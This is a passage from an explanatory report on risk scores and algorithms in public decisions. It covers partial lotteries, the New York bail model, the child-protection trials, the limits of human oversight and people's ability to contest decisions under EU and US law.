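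| The two patients' chances of survival | Recipient's chance of survival if the stronger claim always wins | Recipient's average chance of survival with a weighted lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 50% |
| 75% and 25% | 75% | 62.5% |
| 99% and 1% | 99% | 98% |

In Hooker's case, the lottery lowers the average chance of survival by only about one percentage point, because the weaker patient so rarely wins. The loss is about the same in the nearly equal case. His objection is therefore about the one draw in a hundred that gives the kidney to someone who will almost certainly die. The loss is greatest when the gap between the patients' chances is moderate. With chances of 75% and 25%, the lottery leads to one extra death for every eight kidneys. Both problems are reasons to hold lotteries only among people whose claims are close. Jain and colleagues suggest a partial lottery of this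 kind, which gives some places directly to people with the strongest claims, leaves out those with the weakest, and draws among the rest.

### Drawing lots where the model is unsure

In practice, a deployer has only estimates of people's claims. Jain and colleagues tested partial lotteries on the 2003 Swiss unemployment records described earlier. They used the records of 78,294 people who had received no assistance, 44% of whom stayed out of work for at least a year, and assumed that an employment office had places for a quarter of them. They defined a jobseeker's claim as the probability that the person would stay out of work for at least a year.

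Their most successful method works like this:

1. Train 11 models of the same type, each on a different random half of the training data.
2. Give a place to everyone whom all 11 models rank in the top quarter.
3. Draw lots for the remaining places among people whom only some of the models rank there. Someone whom eight models pick has twice the weight of someone whom four pick.

With 1,000 jobseekers and 250 places, random forest models selected the same people for about 170 places, leaving about 80 for a lottery among roughly 150 others. The table gives each method's precision in picking people who would have been out of work for at least a year. The last column is for a lottery of the same size among people close to the cut-off.

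| Type of model | Places drawn by lot | Precision with no lottery | Precision with a lottery where models disagree | Precision with a lottery near the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 14% | 63.1% | 62.9% | 62.8% |
| Random forest | 32% | 64.3% | 64.1% | 63.7% |
| Decision tree | 74% | 62.9% | 61.5% | 58.9% |

For the random forests, the lottery resulted in only about one fewer correct choice per 500 places, because the models can barely distinguish the people in the draw. Choosing strictly by score would have excluded some of these people because of which past cases happened to be in the training data.

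Lotteries can also reduce the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects. In simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery cut this share by more than 20% while lowering the expected share of successful choices by 2%.

The method protects only some of the people whom a model misjudges. Jain and colleagues found at least one jobseeker who was out of work for a year although all 11 models had predicted a very low risk. The models make the same mistake about such people because they all lack the same information, so the lottery gives them no chance. Jain and colleagues also tried a separate draw among people unlike anyone in the training data. This pool contained 20% of the jobseekers but received only about 2% of the places, so the draw gave each of them very little chance of a place.

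The results also depend on how the office defines a claim. Jain and colleagues counted a place as well used if the person would otherwise have stayed unemployed, whether or not the programme would have helped. Critics of Broome are right that nobody can measure the strength of claims, but a strict ranking relies on the same measurements more heavily.

### Why a lottery suits a school place better than detention

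Some people find lotteries disrespectful. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that we would hardly tolerate a lender who flipped a coin, because it would show little respect for what applicants have at stake. Creel and Hellman answer that someone can have a good reason to choose a lottery, because they think it is the fairest method. This answer is convincing when claims are close or the evidence can't separate them, but it doesn't excuse a lender who flips a coin to avoid reading the applications.

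Officials have already used lotteries to allocate places at schools and medical schools, as well as treatments for COVID-19. During the pandemic, some American jurisdictions gave out emergency rent aid by a lottery that favoured people in more vulnerable neighbourhoods.

When a school has more qualified applicants than places, it must turn some away, and a lottery gives each applicant a chance. A court, by contrast, doesn't have to jail a fixed number of defendants. Jain and colleagues exclude criminal justice from their proposal because courts must judge each defendant separately, not against other defendants. A lottery could put other people at risk by releasing someone whose detention the evidence justifies, or wrong a defendant by detaining him without enough evidence.

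Lotteries can still be suitable for some burdens. Somebody has to serve on juries, and choosing jurors at random spreads the work fairly. A city that can check only some benefit applications could likewise pick a few at random. That would spread part of the burden of being checked and produce the representative data that Amsterdam seems to have lacked.

### What parents think is fair

Most American parents would rather have a predictive model than a lottery decide which pupils get scarce tutoring. *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness* (Johnson and Zhang, 2025) reports a November 2021 survey of a nationally representative sample that included 4,378 current or former parents of schoolchildren. The parents read about a school district that could afford tutors for only 15% of the many pupils who had fallen behind. The district was considering switching to a model that predicts which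 pupils will have to repeat ninth grade.

Johnson and Zhang randomly varied which method the model would replace: a counsellor's judgement, requests from parents, a cut-off based on test scores and family income, or a lottery that gave better odds to pupils with greater academic and financial need. Each parent said whether the model or the existing method was fairer, and how certain they were.

| Existing method | Parents who thought the model was fairer | Average rating (1 = existing method definitely fairer, 3 = unsure, 5 = model definitely fairer) |
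|---|---|---|
| Counsellor's judgement | 54% | 3.12 |
| Parents' requests | 56% | 3.07 |
| Cut-off rule | 61% | 3.17 |
| Weighted lottery | 81% | 3.57 |

On average, parents considered the model fairer than each alternative, but they were close to unsure in every comparison except the one with the lottery. They also disagreed sharply about whether the model was fairer than requests. It seemed fairer to 70% of parents with a college degree but only 40% of those with no more than a high school education, and to 62% of liberals but only 32% of conservatives. In their written answers, nearly all parents wanted tutors to go to the pupils who needed them most, but they disagreed about how to identify those pupils. Some trusted data because they saw it as impartial, while others trusted people who know the child.

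The parents then read that the model had wrongly given low-need ratings to pupils who often moved between districts, many of them from poorer families. Of those who had called the model fairer, 37% now said the district should not use it. The figure was 44% among parents with no more than a high school education and 34% among college graduates. The parents did not read about any failings of the other methods, so the survey can't show whether they would have turned against those too.

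Public acceptance matters because schools need parents to cooperate and people find ways to resist decisions they consider illegitimate. The answers also show which considerations a district should take seriously, such as what families know about their own children.

But acceptance can't show that a method is fair. Parents weren't told how accurate the model was. One praised it because it "would select the students most likely to benefit", although it predicted only who would fail. Less educated parents liked the request system more than others did, even though research suggests that such systems favour better-off families. The lottery's unpopularity is also weak evidence of how parents would view the partial lotteries that Jain and colleagues propose. All pupils were eligible for the lottery in the survey, and some parents objected that a tutor might go to a child who didn't need one. A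 draw only among pupils whom the model can't tell apart would largely avoid that problem, but parents weren't asked about this option.

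## Do decisions improve when officials see a score?

A judge, caseworker or supervisor usually sees a risk score and then makes the decision. To find out whether the score helps, an agency has to compare the decisions its officials make when they see it with those they make when they don't. Much of the best-known evidence compares officials with the model alone, but a model can outperform officials without being useful to them as advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that even a highly accurate recommendation may change little if judges routinely disregard it. To learn whether officials improve on the score, the agency also has to compare their decisions with the ones it would get by following the score automatically.

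### Judges against a model in New York

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges with a model using the records of 758,027 people arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law required judges deciding on release before trial to consider only whether the defendant would come back to court. The model therefore predicted missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record.

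Judges released 48.5% of the people the model rated as the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date.

This doesn't yet show that the model would make better decisions, because a court that followed it would also release some people the judges jailed, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and court records don't mention tattoos. The model can then learn about young defendants only from those without tattoos, so it will underestimate the risk of releasing those who have them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judges' decisions determine which outcomes appear in the data.

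The researchers partly solved the problem by comparing judges. Defendants in New York get whichever judge is on duty, so judges at the same courthouse see similar people. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 76.3%. In effect, the second group took the first group's cases and jailed another 66 people out of every 1,000. The researchers could check how well a model would have chosen which 66 to jail, because the most lenient judges had released similar people and the court had recorded what those people did.

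| Who chooses the extra people to jail | Extra people jailed per 1,000 defendants | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| The stricter judges | 66 | 9.9% |
| The model, jailing as many people | 66 | 20.1% |
| The model, achieving the same fall | 28 | 9.9% |

The stricter judges could have found all 66 among the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only about a third of the extra people they jailed came from that group.

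The comparison would be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting safe defendants in person. To check, the researchers trained a model only on defendants the lenient judges had released, and used it to predict the behaviour of defendants stricter judges had released. The predictions were about right, so the lenient judges don't seem to have been better at spotting safe defendants.

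The study is better known for a more ambitious simulation, in which the model ranked all defendants and decided whom to jail. The model could cut missed court dates by 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail 42% fewer people with no increase in missed dates. An ordinary regression also did better than the judges, though by less. These figures assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Under the researchers' most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, the gains shrink to about 14% and 19%.

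Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to imitate the judges' decisions, then simulated releasing defendants, starting with those it rated most likely to be released by judges. These simulated decisions were better than the judges' real ones. Judges see things that the records omit, but whatever led them to depart from their usual pattern, such as a defendant's appearance or their own mood, seems to have misled them more often than it helped.

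### Do judges have other aims?

A judge who releases a risky defendant may have predicted the risk correctly but had another reason for the release. Perhaps the defendant would lose a job if jailed, or the judge cares more about violence than about missed hearings. In that case, a model that predicts missed court dates better than the judge would not necessarily make better release decisions.

Kleinberg and colleagues tested this objection as far as their data allowed. Choosing whom to jail by their risk of missing court also cut re-arrests by 11% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%. The share of the jail population from ethnic minorities rose slightly, from 88.9% to 90.1%, but a ranking designed to reduce racial disparities could lower that share and still reduce crime.

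Researchers couldn't test aims that nobody records, such as keeping a parent at home. The economist Ashesh Rambachan has developed a way to test whether judges make systematic prediction mistakes. But according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he accepts that the effects of replacing judges with algorithms are ambiguous, because they depend on the policymaker's goals.

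The judges in the study already had a simple score. A local nonprofit gave them a release recommendation based on six questions, such as whether the defendant had a phone. The study therefore can't show that a better score would have improved their decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues say only a trial could show whether it would, because nobody knows how often judges would follow the model.

Experiments with ordinary people also suggest that models often predict better than people do. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment in which people without legal training predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. They got the same result under similar conditions, but algorithms beat people in the three other datasets they tried. The gap was especially large when participants didn't find out immediately whether each prediction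 was right. A judge who releases someone may wait months to find out, and never learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

### Trials in child protection

When someone reports that a child may be at risk, an American child-protection agency has to decide quickly whether to investigate. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to discuss new reports, and they send an investigator in about 30% of cases. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial there from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 2,832 reports about 4,681 children.

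The team could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child in randomly chosen households. It represented the chance that the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The model relied mainly on the family's past dealings with child protection and used no information about the new allegation. Workers didn't have to use the score, but their notes show that they looked at it in at least 73% of cases where it was available.

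Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer later hospital admissions for injuries, though the result falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams could see the score, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a fall of about 0.10. They had registered the six measures in advance, but not the index. The trial found no clear effect on later referrals or foster-care placements.

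The biggest effect was on the most severe cases. The share of children in the worst 1% of the harm index fell by about 60%, which would mean about 20 fewer children. The tool cost about $280,000 over two years, and the public cost of maltreatment is at least $62,500 per child, so the county would have saved money even if the tool had prevented only five cases. But the researchers hadn't registered this analysis in advance either, and outcomes this rare can vary a lot by chance.

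With the score, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, compared with 6% without it. Children whom the teams decided not to investigate also had less harm later, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe. The teams investigated the same share of children as before, but chose different ones. They were no more likely to investigate children with high scores, so the improvement didn't come from obeying the score.

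Grimon and Mills think the score helped mainly by saving workers the effort of piecing together a family's history. The meeting notes support this. Teams with the score were more likely to discuss custody, other children in the home and what had recently changed. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty.

The evidence about fairness is much weaker. Without the score, teams were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and the gap largely disappeared when they had it. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups in this comparison may have had as few as 23. The score also appeared to reduce gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by 50% to 80%, but none of these reductions is statistically distinguishable from zero. Earlier versions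 of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which Grimon and Mills later traced to an error in how their software ran the test.

In a second trial, officials responded more directly to high scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) examined 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest risk, and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

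Fewer reports are a good sign, but weaker evidence than fewer injuries. A child in foster care spends less time with the parents someone might otherwise have reported. Moving children into care could therefore have reduced reports about their homes, whether or not the children were better off.

### Evidence without random assignment

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used a similar score since August 2016, but its system recommends an investigation by default for the highest-risk families, and a supervisor has to override it to prevent one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, compared decisions before and after the county introduced the tool. Staff had been 11 percentage points more likely to investigate referrals involving Black children than white children, and the tool reduced this gap by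 3.3 points. It also roughly halved the racial gap in how often the agency removed children from their homes within three months.

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives fell for both groups. However, they judged errors by whether the agency later removed the child, so the agency's later decisions helped determine which of its earlier ones counted as mistakes. Rhema Vaithianathan, one of the researchers, also led the development of the Colorado tool, which followed the Allegheny one. An outside team should try to repeat the findings, though her role is no reason to dismiss them.

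Vaithianathan also co-wrote a less encouraging study, *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan 2026). In a large county in the western United States, a technical limitation meant that screening teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in the afternoon. The study used this difference to examine the scores' effects in about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-risk families and directed some others to a less intrusive alternative. The effects were small, didn't extend to high-risk families and faded over time.

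### A trial with one judge

The most careful trial of scores in court took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The judge decided whether to release each defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to demand cash bail. In half the cases, the judge saw the scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the pretrial tool described earlier, with a recommendation based on them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues analysed interim data on 1,891 cases in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024).

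They also had to deal with missing outcomes, and random assignment gave them a neat solution. A false positive here is a demand for bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, so

false positives = everyone who would have behaved well − those released on a signature bond who did behave well

The court can't observe the first number, but it should be about the same in both halves of the trial. It therefore cancels out when the halves are compared:

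fall in false positives due to the score = well-behaved releases with the score − well-behaved releases without it

Suppose the judge hears 1,000 cases with the score and 1,000 without it. If 620 released defendants behave well in the first group and 600 in the second, the score has prevented about 20 needless demands for bail. We can make this estimate without guessing how any particular defendant would have behaved.

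In the real trial, seeing the scores made no detectable difference to the judge's errors, whether these were measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when it was hidden. About a quarter of defendants had to post cash bail either way.

Following the recommendation automatically would have produced more false positives than the judge did. This is partly because the recommendation was cash bail in about 36% of cases, so the result reflects a harsher cut-off as well as the quality of the scores. In the New York simulation, by contrast, the model and the judges jailed the same share of people. The Dane County result is a good reason not to follow that recommendation automatically, but it doesn't show that the judge ranked defendants better than the PSA did.

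For new violent crime, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions were better than the recommendation as long as failing to demand bail from someone who then commits a violent crime was less than nearly three times as bad as demanding bail needlessly. Above that ratio, they couldn't tell from the data which was better.

The researchers also tested Llama 3, a language model that Meta released in 2024. They gave it the 12 facts that go into the PSA and asked whether each defendant should have to post bail. Llama 3 also produced more false positives than the judge. This is weak evidence of what a current model could do, because Llama 3 is far behind the models of late 2026 and the researchers didn't train it on past cases. But even a much better model would have had only 12 facts about each person.

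### Why the results differ

| Place | Who decided | Main outcomes | What happened with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado county | Teams from a pool of about 170 workers | Hospital visits | Less harm, but the evidence is borderline |
| Northampton County | Supervisors | Services, foster care, later referrals | More action on the highest risks, fewer later referrals |
| Allegheny County | Screeners and supervisors | Investigations and removals | Smaller racial gaps |
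| Western county | Screening teams | Investigations | Small changes that faded |
| Dane County | One judge | Missed court dates and new crimes | No detectable improvement |

One likely reason is that officials differ in what information they have beyond the model's inputs. The Colorado teams heard the new allegation, while the model relied mainly on the family's history, so each added information the other lacked. A judge can also learn facts that the PSA doesn't include, but the New York study suggests that judges don't always use such information well.

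The number of people making the decisions also matters. Raji and Liu (2025) point out in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that the Dane County trial had only one judge. Its 1,891 cases can give a fairly good estimate of how the scores affected that judge, but more cases before the same judge wouldn't show how other judges would react.

Raji and Liu also argue that the design of a trial can change how officials respond. A judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may ignore them so that she treats all defendants consistently. If the court later showed her a score in every case, she might rely on it more. An official may also stop responding if the tool flags more people than she can deal with, or if she sees it make mistakes. These are plausible reasons a trial might underestimate a tool's effect. But the Colorado teams also saw scores for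 only some families, and their decisions seem to have improved.

Finally, whether a score appears to help can depend on which outcome researchers measure. If Grimon and Mills had measured only how many families the teams investigated, they would have concluded that the score had no effect. Later referrals wouldn't have shown a clear benefit either, although they did show one in Northampton County. An agency that runs a trial should therefore measure what happens to people, preferably using records that its own staff don't create.

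### What officials do with a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports of possible child maltreatment. The county had randomly assigned which teams saw the risk scores.

Workers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. When a score conflicted with their own view, they said the model put too much weight on old history or didn't account for the context. Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which workers changed a decision because of a high score, though they found no workers who opposed the tool on principle.

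Workers can reasonably ignore a middling score, because it adds little to what they already expected. The 1-to-20 scale can also mislead. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of foster care, while a score of 20 meant 48%. The screen showed these percentages, but workers seem to have talked only about the scores.

The transcripts may understate the tool's influence. A score might prompt a team to ask who has custody, and the team could then explain its decision without mentioning the score. But the larger Douglas County trial provides little evidence of a benefit that the transcripts missed. Grimon and Mills report that discussions were slightly shorter and investigation rates changed somewhat, but that the trial was too small to detect effects on children.

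Officials can sometimes tell when a score is wrong. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe research by Maria De-Arteaga and others on a period when a technical fault made Allegheny County's tool show some incorrect scores. Staff decisions generally moved closer to the scores after the county introduced the tool, but staff were less likely to follow the incorrect ones. They could look up much of the family's history themselves, which may have helped them notice the errors.

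Other officials have done worse. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes an experiment in which judges read about invented defendants, sometimes with an estimate of the risk of reoffending. The estimate lowered the chance that judges would imprison an affluent defendant from 59.5% to 44.4%, but raised it for a relatively poor one from 45.8% to 61.2%. The paper also describes a tool for distinguishing types of liver cancer, which made pathologists more accurate when the tool was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

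Officials can also override recommendations unequally, so a tool can contribute to unequal decisions even when it treats two people identically. In Kentucky, judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

### Does a human in the loop protect people?

Governments often answer worries about algorithms by promising that a person will make the final decision. The legal and policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). His argument runs roughly as follows:

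1. Policies allow agencies to use flawed algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting the algorithm's mistakes.
3. Oversight therefore makes flawed tools look acceptable without making them safe.
4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the error.

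Before agencies adopt an algorithm, Green wants them to justify using one at all and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works. He would also require public review of that justification.

The trials partly support the second step of Green's argument. In Dane County, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail even after seeing them, but the researchers found no sign that seeing the scores made the judge's departures from them more accurate. The pathologists made errors by following the tool. But staff in Allegheny County resisted some faulty scores, and the Colorado teams used the score well without simply following it. Green's claim is too strong if it means that people can never provide useful oversight, but an agency can't assume that its own officials will.

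The Colorado trial is less clear about whether oversight made decisions more accurate than they would have been with the score alone. The trial couldn't legally let the score decide for any group of families, so Grimon and Mills simulated this. They assumed that the 30% of children with the highest scores would be investigated. They also assumed, in the model's favour, that children whom only the workers had chosen would be no worse off without a visit. The workers with the score still did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant for realistic effects of an investigation.

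The simulation gives better evidence that the workers limited the score's effect on particular groups. Using the score alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers investigated without it, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm to those children. The workers also had to apply the law, which requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the family has no history. The model had no data on the allegations.

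None of these trials measured who gets blamed for bad outcomes, but the prospect of blame can influence decisions. A lenient recommendation may protect a judge from blame, because the judge can point to it if the person released commits a crime. A high score may expose the judge to more blame, because a judge who ignores it and is wrong will look reckless. If officials are criticised only for the risky people they release, they have a reason to follow high scores and override low ones, regardless of which are more accurate.

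### When oversight is worth having

The official needs information that the model lacks. An official who sees only the facts that went into the score can check little except the arithmetic. The Colorado county left the new allegation out of its model for workers to assess, partly so that they would see their own judgement as necessary. The extra information must also be useful for the decision, and a defendant's clothes or manner may not be.

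Using that information takes time. In Colorado, nearly all the measured benefit came from cases that teams found hard, including the roughly one in four they discussed for at least 15 minutes. An agency that buys a score to halve the time spent on each case may lose the discussion that made the score useful.

Officials also need the authority to disagree with the score. The Colorado workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring it. In Allegheny County, supervisors can override the default for high-risk families, but accepting it is easier. Whether such a default is desirable depends on how good the overrides are. Before the Colorado workers had the tool, automatically investigating the cases with the highest scores might have helped, because some of the children they passed over came to serious harm. Once workers could see the scores, the children they passed over did much better,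 so a compulsory rule would probably have added little.

Finally, the agency has to measure whether overrides improve decisions, which is harder than counting them. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 200 people and a judge releases 100 of them, of whom 20 miss court. If 35 people would have missed court in a random 100 of the 200, the judge chose well, but if 20 would have, the judge did no better than choosing at random. The agency can't tell from court records which is true, because the other 100 were in jail. The records help even less when a judge detains someone the tool would have released, because then there is no outcome to check.

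A court can learn more by withholding scores at random, as Dane County did, or by comparing judges who release different shares of similar defendants. It should also compare judges with the tool at the same release rate.

Officials need to hear the results too. Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, call screeners didn't learn what happened to the families they had considered, so they had little chance to improve. Measurement also has to continue after the first trial. When its trial ended, the Colorado county made the score available for every new referral, so it had no comparison group for checking whether the benefits lasted.

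## What must a person be able to contest?

People affected by a decision can often spot errors that officials miss, because they know their own lives. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn the grounds of a decision, correct errors in them and have the decision reviewed. Leaving out one of these steps can make the others useless.

### One refused applicant

Consider an invented applicant, Nadia, who asks a lender for a loan to buy a car. The lender gets risk scores from a credit agency and refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 10%. The agency's formula is very simple:

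risk = 2% + 3 points for each missed payment + 1 point for each month without pay in the past year

Nadia's file shows two missed payments and six months without pay, so her risk is 2 + 6 + 6 = 14%. One of the missed payments belongs to another woman with the same name. Nadia did go six months without pay, but she was on leave from a permanent job to care for her father, and she has just gone back to work.

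Removing the other woman's missed payment lowers her risk to 11%, which is still too high. She will get the loan only if someone also accepts that her leave is weak evidence of whether she can repay. The leave adds six percentage points, and without them her risk is 5%.

| Step | What Nadia needs | What happens if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing a model was used | The lender names the agency and says it relied on a score | She has no reason to contact the agency |
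| Seeing her data | A copy of her file | She never finds the other woman's missed payment |
| Learning the main grounds | A statement that missed payments and months without pay raised her risk | She doesn't know that her leave mattered, so she doesn't mention it |
| Correcting errors | The agency removes the wrong entry | Her score stays at 14%, and the next lender sees it too |
| Arguing that her case is exceptional | A chance to explain the leave | Her corrected file still gives 11% |
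| Getting a real review | Someone at the lender who can approve the loan | A sympathetic employee agrees with her, but the refusal stands |

An explanation can't replace access to the data. A popular kind, the counterfactual explanation, shows what change would have altered the result. The lender could truthfully tell Nadia that it would have accepted her if she had gone four fewer months without pay. She would then know that the leave counted against her, but she still wouldn't know about the wrong entry.

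"Algorithmic recourse" is a person's ability to get a better result by changing their situation. Once the agency has corrected her file, Nadia needs to lose only one more point, but she would have to wait seven months for the first month of her leave to drop out of the record. Recourse is useful to people whose scores are right, but it doesn't help someone who should have been accepted. It can also reward pointless effort. Wang and colleagues note that people try to improve their credit scores by taking out shop credit cards they don't need, which favours those who know how the scores work.

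### Why people should be able to contest decisions

One reason to let people contest their records is that the records contain many mistakes. In a 2013 study by the US Federal Trade Commission, about one in five people disputed an error that an agency then corrected on at least one of their three main credit reports. Most of those errors made little difference to the person's score, but the people affected were in a good position to find them.

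A person may also know a fact that would immediately change an official's mind but that the software has no field for, as *When is automated decision making legitimate?* points out. The paper adds that people may feel an institution doesn't respect them if they can't correct it or describe mitigating circumstances. This concern applies even when a hearing would not have changed the result.

A third reason is to limit the power of whoever writes the software. American agencies normally have to consult the public when they make rules, and give people notice and a hearing when they apply them. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argued that automation weakens both protections. A programmer who mistranslates a policy into code changes the rule for everyone without consultation, and the people affected may not learn enough to challenge the result. Citron's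 examples include Colorado's benefits system, into which programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules between 2004 and 2007. She wanted such systems to record which rules they applied in each case.

Citron was writing mainly about software that applies written rules. Such a record for a prediction would show that Nadia's leave added six points, but not whether it should have added them.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh makes a broader argument in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). In outline:

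1. People have a strong interest in being able to stand up for themselves in institutions that have power over them and that they can't easily avoid.
2. To do this they need to know how the institution decides, both beforehand, so that they can plan, and afterwards, so that they can hold it to account.
3. Opaque decisions prevent this.
4. Institutions therefore owe people explanations.

The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg argues that institutions require human officials to give reasons because officials are opaque too. Nobody can look inside a loan officer's head, but other people can check whether the officer's stated reason is true and whether it justifies the decision, even if it doesn't describe what the officer was really thinking. The same is true of reasons given for a score.

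Because Vredenburgh's right rests on an interest, a large enough burden could outweigh it. An explanation that takes a lot of work to produce would be hard to justify for a holiday offer, but easy to justify for a refusal of parole.

### Why a prediction is harder to dispute than a fact

Wang and colleagues imagine a state, West Dakota, that gives teenagers a driving licence only if they pass both a driving test and a computerised assessment of their risk of having an accident in the next year. A girl who fails the driving test can ask to retake it. But if she fails the risk assessment, she can't prove that she wouldn't have crashed, because she isn't allowed to drive. Even if the state let her drive and she had no accident, that would prove little, because a driver with a 20% risk of an accident still has an 80% chance of avoiding one.

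Nadia can dispute the facts in her credit record, and she can object that the model gives weight to something it shouldn't, such as her neighbourhood. But to show that its percentages are wrong for people like her, she would need data on many of them. Suppose she suspects that people returning from leave default only half as often as the credit agency predicts. Among 100 such borrowers with a predicted risk of 10%, the agency would expect 10 defaults, and chance could easily move that number by three in either direction. Five defaults would be suspicious but not conclusive, and Nadia can't get the records anyway. A regulator or charity with access to the data is much better placed to make this challenge.

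An individual can usually argue that the model has put her in the wrong group. Nadia argues that she belongs with people on leave from permanent jobs, not with everyone who has gone six months without pay. The formula treats the two groups alike, so someone has to be willing to hear her argument.

A judge's hunch that a defendant will reoffend is no easier to disprove than a machine's prediction. A published formula is easier to challenge in one way, because anyone can recalculate the score with different facts, which nobody can do with a judge's intuition. But a defendant can tell the judge something new and hope to change the judge's mind.

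### People who never learn of a decision

Most of these steps assume the person has received a refusal. Los Angeles County phones only the people its model has selected, so the others hear nothing. Of the roughly 7,000 eligible people who become homeless, about 4,500 were never on the county's list, and few will know there was a list. Hospital patients whose scores are too low for an extra-care programme are in the same position.

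Writing to everyone the county passes over would mean sending about 90,000 letters telling people that a computer had estimated their risk of becoming homeless. It would be cheaper and less alarming to let people apply as well, as some Bay Area programmes do, or to let doctors and caseworkers refer them. A public description of the programme would also help, since people can't ask for their data if they don't know that anyone used it.

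### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles let people see and correct their data and get "meaningful information about the logic involved".

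The word "solely" seemed to leave a large gap. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA said it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. But the lender didn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so neither company could fully explain the refusal. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Whether the ruling covers an official who treats a score as one consideration among several is still open to argument.

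In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a customer couldn't get a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a form the person can understand. A complicated formula isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the person how different data would have changed the result. Nadia's case shows why they also need to see the data. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see.

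The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 by moving it away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that by March 2026 a draft compromise among member states had dropped the proposal. That draft was not a final decision.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" the output of certain high-risk systems, so it can apply even when an official makes the final choice. A person who believes such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article gives no right to have the decision changed.

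It is also unclear when people can start using the right in Article 86. Most of the Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that an amendment passed that summer postponed the rules on which systems count as high-risk, along with the main duties for those systems. For uses such as hiring, education and access to essential services, both now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment didn't postpone Article 86. A refused applicant could therefore argue that the right already exists, while a deployer could reply that no system is legally high-risk yet.

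### A secret score in an American court

The best-known American case, *State v. Loomis*, gave the defendant much less ability to contest the prediction. A Wisconsin judge had referred to COMPAS risk scores when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he couldn't check the scores' accuracy because the company kept its method secret.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016. It reasoned that he could check his own answers and the public records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limits, including that its workings are secret and that its scores describe groups. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

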